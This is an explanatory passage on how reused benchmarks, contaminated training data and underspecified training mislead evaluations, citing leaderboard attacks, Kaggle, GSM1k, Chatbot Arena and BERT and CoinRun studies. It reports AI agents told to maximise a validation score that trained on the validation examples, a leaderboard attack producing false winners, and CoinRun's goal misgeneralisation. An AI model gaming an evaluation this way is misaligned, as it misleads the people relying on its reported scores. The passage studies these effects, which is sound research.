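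The leaderboard gave one of two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, it showed a router's overall score only when that score set a new record. With Pareto feedback, it showed the router's score on every task, unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on all the tasks and better on at least one.

The table shows results from 250 repetitions with different splits of the examples. The score gap is the largest difference during the attack between the published best score and the best score on held-out examples. The table gives its 90th percentile, in percentage points. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused examples but not on the held-out ones.

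| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused examples | Submissions | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
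| Average | | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

Pareto feedback did more damage than scalar feedback on all four benchmarks. The difference in score gap was largest on the Open LLM Leaderboard, at about 8.5 points. The difference in false winners was largest on HELM Lite, where Pareto feedback revealed the scores of about 13,000 routers in an average repetition and scalar feedback revealed almost none. The final router never ranked first on the held-out examples. On HELM Capabilities with Pareto feedback, its average rank was 1.3 on the reused examples and 5.7 on the held-out ones. It still ranked quite high among the 68 real models because both models behind it were strong.

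LiveBench had only 204 reused examples, so part of its score gap is sampling error that would have appeared without any attack. The Open LLM comparison included just seven real models, which made first place easier to reach.

Allouah and Duchi also tried requiring each new leader to win by a margin. A margin of 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities reduced the share of false winners to 66.8% under Pareto feedback and 8.4% under scalar feedback. Larger margins reduced it further but can hide real improvements.

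The experiment shows that feedback on many criteria can make a leaderboard misleading even when the organisers restrict that feedback, but, as Allouah and Duchi acknowledge, it doesn't show that ordinary developers cause this much damage. Few developers would submit 32,768 random combinations of two existing models, and checks of older benchmarks against fresh examples have found much less harm from reuse than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt suggested a reason for this: researchers who respond only to clear improvements on the best score so far are in effect following the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi's theorem weakens that explanation for benchmarks with many rankings, where far more entries can count as clear improvements. To find out whether ordinary development is safe on those benchmarks, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and then check whether the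 gains persist on fresh examples.

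## Experiments: old benchmarks checked against fresh test sets

Researchers can check whether years of reuse have made a test misleading by building a second test the same way and scoring the existing models on it. Several groups have done this for well-known tests, and most found that reuse did far less harm than worst-case theory allows.

### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had competed for almost a decade on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They had often tuned their models directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

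1. They took candidate images from the original sources. For CIFAR-10 this was a larger collection called Tiny Images. For ImageNet it was the photo-sharing site Flickr, and they used only photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals.
2. People then checked that each image matched its label. Two of the researchers did this for CIFAR-10, in place of the students its creators had paid. For ImageNet, at least ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each image.
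3. The team drew 2,000 images for the new CIFAR-10 test and 10,000 for the new ImageNet test, and scored models from a decade of research on them.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 10 points on ImageNet, a loss equal to about five years of progress on ImageNet. Sampling error can't explain drops this large, because the 95% margin of error for 10,000 images is at most about 1 point.

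| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
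| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The ranking hardly changed. Across all the models, a straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one quite well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Both slopes are above 1, so each point that researchers gained on the old tests came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. If the later models had scored higher because they fit the old images, their advantage would have shrunk on the new images and the slopes would be below 1.

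Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on their new ImageNet test to a small distribution shift. They divide the drop into three parts: adaptation to the old images, a difference between the two distributions, and sampling error in the new images. To test how much the distribution could matter, they built three versions of the new test from the same pool of Flickr photographs, selecting images by how often Mechanical Turk workers had picked them as examples of their class. When the team roughly matched the rate for the original images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower when they used images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher when they used the most popular images in each class. All three versions had correct labels, but the difference in accuracy between them was about as large as the gap between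 the best and worst convolutional networks published since AlexNet.

This shows that a subtle shift could have caused the drop, but not that it did. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation might have lowered every model's score by roughly the same number of points, which would also leave the ranking intact. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and others traced much of the drop to the matching itself. Only a few workers judged each image, so some images got a rate above their true one by luck. The new images were therefore harder than their rates suggested, which is an instance of regressional Goodhart. After correcting for this, they could not account for about 3.6 of the 11.7 points.

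### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, a test of handwritten digits from 1994, allows a tighter comparison. Its creators prepared 60,000 test images but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them from the original handwriting collection, using a two-paragraph description of the processing and some old code. They adjusted their version of the processing until its output matched the known training images almost exactly.

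LeNet-5, a network design from the 1990s, misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 0.81% of their reconstructions, so the reconstruction had not made the digits noticeably harder. Its error rate on the 50,000 rediscovered digits was 1.08%. The best model's error rate rose from 0.24% to 0.32%. The models ranked almost the same on the rediscovered digits as on the old test, and the best model remained the best.

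These increases are small in percentage points but larger in relative terms: VGG-11, a more recent network, made errors 43% more often. Yadav and Bottou take this as evidence that reuse does some damage, though much less than people had feared. But all the models were scored on the same official test set, so if those 10,000 digits were easy, every model would do worse on the others even without any tuning. The official digits were also not a purely random draw, since nearly half came from 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, who wrote very clearly.

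Yadav and Bottou also explain why a ranking can stay reliable when the scores behind it no longer are. Suppose one model gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong. The first fails on 40 digits that the second gets right, and the second fails on 10 that the first gets right. Only these 50 digits matter for the comparison, because a digit that both models get right or both get wrong affects their scores equally. The conclusion that the second model is better holds at 95% confidence even if it is one of 4,545 such comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments the margin of error on the first model's error rate is 0.5 points, more than the 0.3 points between the models.

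### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle runs machine learning competitions in which anyone can submit predictions. It normally splits each test set at random into a public part, used for the scores entrants see during the contest, and a private part, used for the final ranking. Both parts come from the same distribution, so a model that does much better on the public part has probably overfitted to it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

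They examined the 34 competitions scored by accuracy most closely. In all but one, public and private scores were nearly equal across submissions as a whole. The exception was a robot surface-detection contest whose organisers had not split the data properly at random. Average differences between the two scores were mostly within 2 points and were negative about as often as positive. Five contests had larger gaps, and all five had either a faulty split or a very small test set, in one case with only 90 public examples.

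Over-fitting should be worst among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top 10% of submissions. In the four most popular contests, which had up to 35,247 submissions, the typical gap was still no more than about 1 point, and in one of them the private scores were higher. However, in a statistical test, they found more large gaps than random splitting should produce, especially among the top submissions. Some of this excess may be mild over-fitting, and some may arise because the test treated submissions as independent, although many entrants used the same software and so submitted similar models. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against over-fitting.

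Individual entrants have certainly over-fitted. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private data. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, uses the private leaderboard because submissions were seen to over-fit the public one. Such cases are consistent with the overall result, since the leading scores are often so close that an entrant who loses a fraction of a point drops several places. A later review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), again found that public and private scores generally rise together, with considerable variation.

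### Tuning directly on the test set

A Kaggle gap combines the effects of everything entrants did. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) isolated one practice that textbooks forbid, choosing hyperparameters on the same examples that supply the final score. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the model is. Developers are supposed to choose them using a separate validation set, but several widely used programs use the test set instead.

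The researchers tested eight types of model on each of five benchmarks. They repeated the following procedure 30 times for each type, training 36,000 models in all.

1. They divided the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. They drew 30 random combinations of settings and trained a model with each.
3. They picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
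4. They subtracted the test score of the first from that of the second.

The table gives results for three of the benchmarks. MNIST-1D is a simplified variant of MNIST, and the task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. The first two columns give the range across the eight types of model.

| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set | Standard deviation between repetitions | Share of repetitions with no gain |
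|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 1.76 to 2.54 points | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0.21 to 0.29 points | 48.3% |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 1.21 to 1.41 points | 12.9% |

When there was no gain, it was almost always because the same combination of settings had won on both sets. The gains were similar across types of model, so the ranking stayed the same on three of the five benchmarks. On the other two, one pair of adjacent model types with almost equal scores swapped places.

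Fregonara and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant for every type of model on every benchmark. This is a weak finding because the gain can never be negative, since the model with the best test score can't score below another model from the same group of 30. The size of the gains is more informative and supports the conclusion that this kind of tuning does little harm when everyone does it.

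Tuning on the test set can still mislead if only some developers do it. On MRPC, DeBERTa scored 86.23% and RoBERTa scored 85.96% when the researchers tuned both models on the validation set. Tuning on the test set raised RoBERTa's score to 87.13%, so a RoBERTa team that did this would have beaten a DeBERTa team that tuned on the validation set. Fregonara and colleagues encourage researchers to report the practice openly, which would at least let readers avoid such comparisons.

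The experiment used random searches of 30 combinations, with one follow-up of 100. No search used earlier scores to decide what to try next, so the experiment can't measure the effect of many teams learning from each other's results over several years.

### Why reuse did so little harm

The majority-vote attack described earlier gained 19 points from only 400 sets of random answers. Ordinary developers don't attack a test this way, and researchers have proposed several reasons why developers' usual methods reveal and exploit so little information about the test. One, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that developers respond only to clear improvements on the best score so far.

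Another reason is that the models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. This happened for 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. When two models fail on nearly the same images, a lucky test sample helps both about equally, so testing the second adds little to the chance of getting a misleadingly high score.

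Using the ordinary union bound, researchers can score 257,397 models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and have 95% confidence that every score is within 1 point of the truth, provided the models are fixed in advance and have an accuracy of 75.6%. Mania and colleagues show that accounting for how similar the models are allows about four times as many. This helps, but most of the reassurance comes from the size of the test set. Similarity also improves the guarantees for models chosen adaptively, by an amount that depends on how similar all the models a developer might have tried would be.

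ImageNet's 1,000 classes provide further protection. In a yes/no test, an attacker who learns that an answer is wrong knows the right one, but with 1,000 classes there are 999 left to try. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the number of scores an attacker needs for a given amount of over-fitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. An attacker with a good model can weaken this protection by considering only the model's top few guesses for each image. Even so, the best attack they tried on ImageNet gained only about 3 points after 5,000 queries. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, though, since Kaggle's "Dogs vs. Cats" contest had only two and was not among the five with unusually large gaps.

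Another explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. An expert might reproduce one after learning only its type, its size and a few training settings, and a description that short can hold very little information about individual test examples. In 2021 Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed estimating over-fitting from the length of the description a model's developer would need to give a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test.

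### Research agents with short memories

Bertran, Roth and Wu tested the idea on AI agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). Agents suit this experiment because a new agent has no information about an earlier agent's work except what its prompt contains. All the agents used the language model Claude Opus.

1. An explorer agent wrote training code, trained a model and received its score on a validation set. It repeated this up to several hundred times, using each score to decide what to try next.
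2. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, another agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. A fresh agent received only this summary, the training data and some starter code, and trained its own model.

Given 32-token summaries, the fresh agents matched the explorer in 38 of 41 cases across eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. With an empty summary, they did only as well as the explorer's first attempt. In one language-modelling run, 16 tokens were enough, but performance collapsed at 8 tokens, when the summary no longer included settings such as the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each adjustment).

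The fresh agent could do up to 5% worse than the explorer and still count as a "match". For a model with 90% accuracy this is 4.5 points, so a match doesn't rule out over-fitting of the size found on Kaggle. The formal guarantee is also loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^160 possible 32-token summaries, and the union bound over all of them has a margin of about 20 points for 5,000 validation examples. Bertran and colleagues point out that only a tiny fraction of these summaries are sensible, but nobody yet has a good way to count them. The explorer's models scored about as well on a further set of examples that it never saw as on the validation set, which is more direct evidence against over-fitting.

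In another version, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten its previous best. With this one bit of feedback per model, it did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are few enough possible feedback histories to give a margin of 2.4 to 4.7 points on 5,000 examples. On the five tasks where the guarantee applied, validation scores differed from scores on unseen examples by at most 1.9 points.

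Finally, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. Many trained their models on these examples. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was over 10% better than the result on unseen examples. Fresh agents could not reproduce any of those 38 results from 128-token summaries, though they also failed in 6 of the other 64 cases. Failure to reproduce a result from a short summary may therefore be a useful warning sign, at least for over-fitting as blatant as this.

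In their experiment, Bertran and colleagues assume that an agent can learn about the validation set only through the scores it receives. But a language model may have been trained on parts of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The researchers give reasons to doubt that this affected their results, but say that only data collected after the model was trained could settle the question.

### When the test is in the training data

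For most language models, contamination adds to the effects of reuse. As Talwar's argument showed, an evaluator who sees only a model's answers to leaked questions usually can't tell knowledge from memorisation, but new questions can separate the two. GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains about 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Hugh Zhang and others at the data company Scale AI, describes a replacement called GSM1k. Human writers wrote about 1,200 new problems without help from language models, and the team matched them to the originals on measures such as the number of steps in the solution and the share of people who could solve them.

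The gaps varied widely between models. The worst-affected models of that time scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had memorised some of those problems. But the association was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation of exact text probably wasn't the only cause. Developers could also have trained on similar problems, or chosen among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

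Contamination threatens rankings more than the reuse of ImageNet did. ImageNet researchers mostly trained on the same images and saw the same kind of feedback, so the effects on their models were similar. Developers of language models collect their own training data, and one developer's data may contain many more test questions than another's. Even so, the models with the largest gaps on GSM1k solved many problems they could not have seen, so memorisation accounted for only part of their ability.

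In *MathArena* (2025), Mislav Balunović and others scored models on mathematics competitions soon after each took place, so that the questions were less likely to be in the training data. They found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, although the best models also did well on new and harder contests. Comparing two years of a competition is less precise than comparing GSM8K with GSM1k, because one year's questions may be harder. A new contest also stops being a fresh test once its questions enter later models' training data.

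### Choosing which scores to publish

Fresh questions don't prevent developers from testing several models and publishing only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site ranks models by these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and others reported that a few companies had tested many private versions of their models there and could withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

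If all 27 versions had been equally good and their errors independent, the best score would on average have been about two standard errors too high. Votes on new prompts after release can correct that overestimate, but they can't remove the advantage a model gets from pleasing these particular voters, perhaps through a friendly tone or attractive formatting, because the later votes reward the same qualities.

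Singh and others also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with publicly available parameters had together received less than a third. In one experiment, training on Arena data improved a model's results by up to 112% in relative terms. The site's operators, LMArena, replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to any developer. They disputed several figures and objected that the 112% came from a separate benchmark of 500 prompts, scored by an automated judge rather than by human votes. The experiment therefore shows less about the Arena ranking itself. The best of many private scores still needs a statistical correction, which outsiders can't make unless they know how many versions a developer tested.

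### What both tests leave out

A rebuilt test can reveal over-fitting to the old sample if the new examples come from the same distribution, or if researchers can estimate the effect of the difference. It gives no direct evidence about inputs that neither test covers. The new ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, like the old ones, so high scores on both would not show that a model can recognise the same objects in images from a car's camera at night. GSM1k has the same limit because it contains only school arithmetic.

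A second random test also adds little information about rare inputs. With another 1,000 patients, the chance that the triage test includes anyone from the group that makes up 1 in 10,000 patients would rise only from about 10% to 18%.

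## Experiments: rules with equal scores that behave differently elsewhere

To look for differences that random tests miss, researchers can train several rules in the same way, confirm that their ordinary test scores match, and then test them on unusual inputs. Their scores on those inputs sometimes differ by a fraction of a point and sometimes by more than 60 points.

### What underspecification means

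D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many rules with nearly the same error on the training distribution. Let R(f) be the true error of rule f on that distribution, R_min the lowest true error that the procedure can reach, and ε a small tolerance. The set of these rules is then:

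F* = {f : training could return f, and R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

Many of the rules that fit 1,000 triage records would do badly on the next 1,000 patients, but every rule in F* would do well. A larger random test therefore doesn't help choose between the rules in F*. The choice matters when those rules behave differently on inputs from another distribution.

Statisticians call all the rules in a class whose error is below some threshold a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashōmon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) describes a related problem, predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate rules disagree about particular inputs from the tested distribution. Two triage rules that each have a true error of 3% can disagree on at most 6% of patients,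 because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they differ. This limit does not carry over to a different mix of patients.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) propose a measure of underspecification in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They take the largest group of rules that all do well on the training and validation data but give different answers on almost every input from elsewhere, and calculate what share of the hypothesis class it makes up. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for yes/no questions. Among any three rules, at least two must give the same answer to each question, so no more than two rules can all disagree with each other almost everywhere. In their experiments, they instead look for rules that rely on different features of the input.

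### Ambiguous data and misleading data

A rule can also fail in use because relying on the wrong cue made it more accurate on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph didn't show, so the most accurate rule on those photographs may have had to use the ink. In a clinic that used the network to help diagnose a lesion, the ink would not be there yet.

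In underspecification, the data don't determine which cue a rule should use. Teney and colleagues give the example of photographs in which cars appear in cities and birds appear in nature. A rule based on the object's shape and one based on the background can both label these photographs correctly, and would disagree only on a photograph such as a bird in a street. Because both cues work equally well, collecting more photographs of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity. If the background had predicted the labels better than the shape, more such photographs would have reinforced the mistake of relying on it.

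D'Amour and colleagues also give an example with only two unknown numbers. A standard model of an epidemic has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate:

growth rate = β − 1/D

Early case counts reveal only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1. If nothing slows the epidemic, the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. A program that fits the model to early data will return one pair or another depending on where its search starts. Epidemiologists therefore also use other evidence, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

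### Retraining with a new random seed

For large networks, nobody can list the members of F*, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it.

1. They trained the same kind of network on the same data several times, changing only the random seed or a similarly minor detail. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting parameters and the order of the examples.
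2. They confirmed that the resulting rules had nearly equal scores on ordinary held-out examples.
3. They ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.
4. They checked how widely the stress-test scores varied, whether the ordinary scores predicted them, and whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

They used three types of stress test. A stratified test scores each group separately, so a hospital might compare its triage rule's accuracy for patients over 80 with its accuracy for everyone else. A shifted test uses examples from a different distribution, such as another hospital's records. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks the effect on the output. For example, adding nausea to the record of a patient with crushing chest pain should never change "urgent" to "can wait".

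Networks with equal test scores could still differ in true error. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, checked this by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seeds. The best and worst test scores were 1.4 points apart. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the networks in the top quarter on one half were just 0.02 points better than average on the other. Almost all of the variation in test scores was luck on particular images, and the standard deviation of true error across networks was about 0.03 points.

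Jordan then retrained an ImageNet network 1,000 times. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across these networks was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. With that much variation, a group of 50 retrained networks will usually include two that differ by more than a point on sketches. The variance on each of the three shifted test sets was at least six times the variance on a rebuilt ImageNet test, and Jordan reports that the reason is unknown.

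### Image and medical models

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images. They tested both on ImageNet photographs with artificial defects, such as coarse pixels or low contrast, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

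| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the 50 ResNet-50 copies had a standard deviation more than 20 times as large on coarsely pixelated images as on ordinary ImageNet. If the scores on the pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would typically be about 11 points apart. The copies' ordinary scores did not help predict which would do better on the damaged images. Pairs of copies also disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

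However, coarse pixels lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, far more than the difference between copies. Most of the loss was therefore common to all the copies, and choosing a lucky seed would have recovered only a small part of it. The experiment still shows that ordinary accuracy does not fully determine a network's robustness.

The medical results support the same conclusion but are less precise. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more between copies on images from a camera type missing from the training data, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller number of these images did not fully explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave probabilities that were similarly reliable for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability for the new one.

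D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions and compared its accuracy across skin types. Accuracy varied between copies by more than chance would readily explain for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03). Four independent tests with no real effect would still produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and it is too weak to establish that the seed determines how fairly the network treats different skin types.

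Linear formulas, like neural networks, can have this problem. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear formulas for predicting eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants occur together so consistently that a formula can use any one of them in place of the others, and each formula used a different selection. All the formulas did about equally well on new British participants, but their results varied much more on participants from other backgrounds. The correlation between the formulas' rankings in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

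### A hundred versions of BERT

The largest differences appear in language tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They repeated the training 100 times from the same pretrained model, changing only the order of the examples and the starting parameters of the small final layer. On ordinary held-out sentences, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two versions gave the same answer for 93.1% of the examples on average.

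A model can often get the training data right by assuming that a second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. The HANS stress test targets this shortcut. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%. On sentences with an added phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

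Some failures hardly varied across versions of BERT. Nearly every version wrongly inferred "The senators helped the managers" from "The senators were helped by the managers", and none got more than 4% of such pairs right. The versions differed much more in how they handled a simple swap of subject and object.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence that the more and less successful versions had settled in separate "basins". A basin is a region of parameter settings with low training error, separated from other such regions by settings with higher error. McCoy and colleagues had suggested this kind of explanation. If several basins are equally good on the training data, small chance differences can determine which one a network ends up in.

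D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, pretraining it five times and then training each pretrained model 20 times. The 100 resulting models again had nearly equal ordinary scores, which hardly predicted their results on HANS. The pretraining seed also affected many of the stress-test results, so a company that builds on someone else's pretrained model can inherit weaknesses that its own retraining won't reveal.

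The 100 models showed similar variation in gender stereotypes. One contrastive test compares the similarity score a model gives to "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" with the score it gives to "a doctor is walking" and "a man is walking". If gender does not affect the scores, the two should be equal for every occupation. Across the models, the correlation between the difference in scores and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. This correlation was only weakly related to accuracy on the main task, which suggests that doing the task well did not require the stereotype.

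### Shortcuts and goals that training leaves open

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Both the ink marks and the word-overlap assumption fit this definition. A shortcut can therefore arise because the data favour it or because they don't rule it out.

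Teney and colleagues deliberately looked for alternative shortcuts. They trained several models on the same questions about photographs, penalising them for responding to the same input features as each other and for using features that never vary in natural images. They obtained three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the pictures. This method can uncover ambiguities that changing the seed would miss, because ordinary training may favour the same shortcut every time.

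*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun as a test in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. During training, the goals "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore earn the same reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The reward was correct throughout, so the developers had not rewarded a wrong cue more than the right one.

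An agent running to the right may hit the coin by accident, so the share of levels in which it collects the coin can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may reflect only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lay in view behind it.

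The agent became more likely to pursue the coin as researchers varied the coin's position more during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in new levels. The training levels did not have to cover every coin position, as long as they broke the link between the coin and the wall.

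CoinRun also shows a limit of the retraining experiments. Every copy of an agent could run to the wall even though the training data don't determine which goal is correct. Disagreement between copies is evidence of underspecification, but they may agree only because they share an inductive bias.

### When scores rise together

Progress on benchmarks often carries over to new conditions, so ordinary test scores do give some information about behaviour elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by John Miller and others, compared the accuracy of a wide range of models on their original test distributions and on shifted ones. The tasks included recognising everyday objects, classifying satellite images and identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. On many tasks, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other after rescaling. The relationship held across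 different network designs, training settings and amounts of data.

The BiT results fit this pattern. BiT was 10 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 26 points more accurate on ObjectNet, while copies of either network typically differed by half a point or less. The ordinary score is therefore useful for choosing between the two networks. The line describes how average performance changes between models of very different quality, whereas underspecification concerns the differences that remain between models with the same score. Those differences were small on ObjectNet compared with the gain from a better network, but very large in BERT's handling of swapped subjects and objects.

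The line also has exceptions. Miller and others found that ordinary scores predicted shifted scores less well for some artificial image defects and for detecting tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. In a 2022 paper, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Damien Teney and others found cases in which models with higher ordinary scores did worse on the shifted data. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of their choice of models. Standard training tends to produce models that rely on similar features, while the reversal appears among models that use different ones.

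The ink marks illustrate how a reversal can happen. Suppose several networks differ mainly in how much weight they give the ink. More weight raises a network's score on the marked photographs but lowers its accuracy on unmarked ones. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024), Amartya Sanyal and others showed that wrong labels, combined with many irrelevant features, can also reverse the relationship. A network uses the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, so shifts in the values of those features disturb its answers. Larger datasets did not remove the effect and sometimes made it worse.

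Developers can use the line to predict performance after a shift only if they have reason to think the new shift resembles those where the line held. Teney and colleagues similarly concluded from their definition of underspecification that developers cannot use ordinary scores to identify the best model for a different distribution without further assumptions. Such assumptions may be reasonable for another collection of everyday photographs, but they would be wrong for the ink marks.

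### Language models with equal test loss

Developers train large language models to predict text and measure their mistakes with a test loss, which is low when the model gives the actual next word a high probability. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that models with a perfect test loss could still differ in important abilities. They trained small models on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". These strings follow two rules: the number of a's equals the number of b's, and no a comes after a b.

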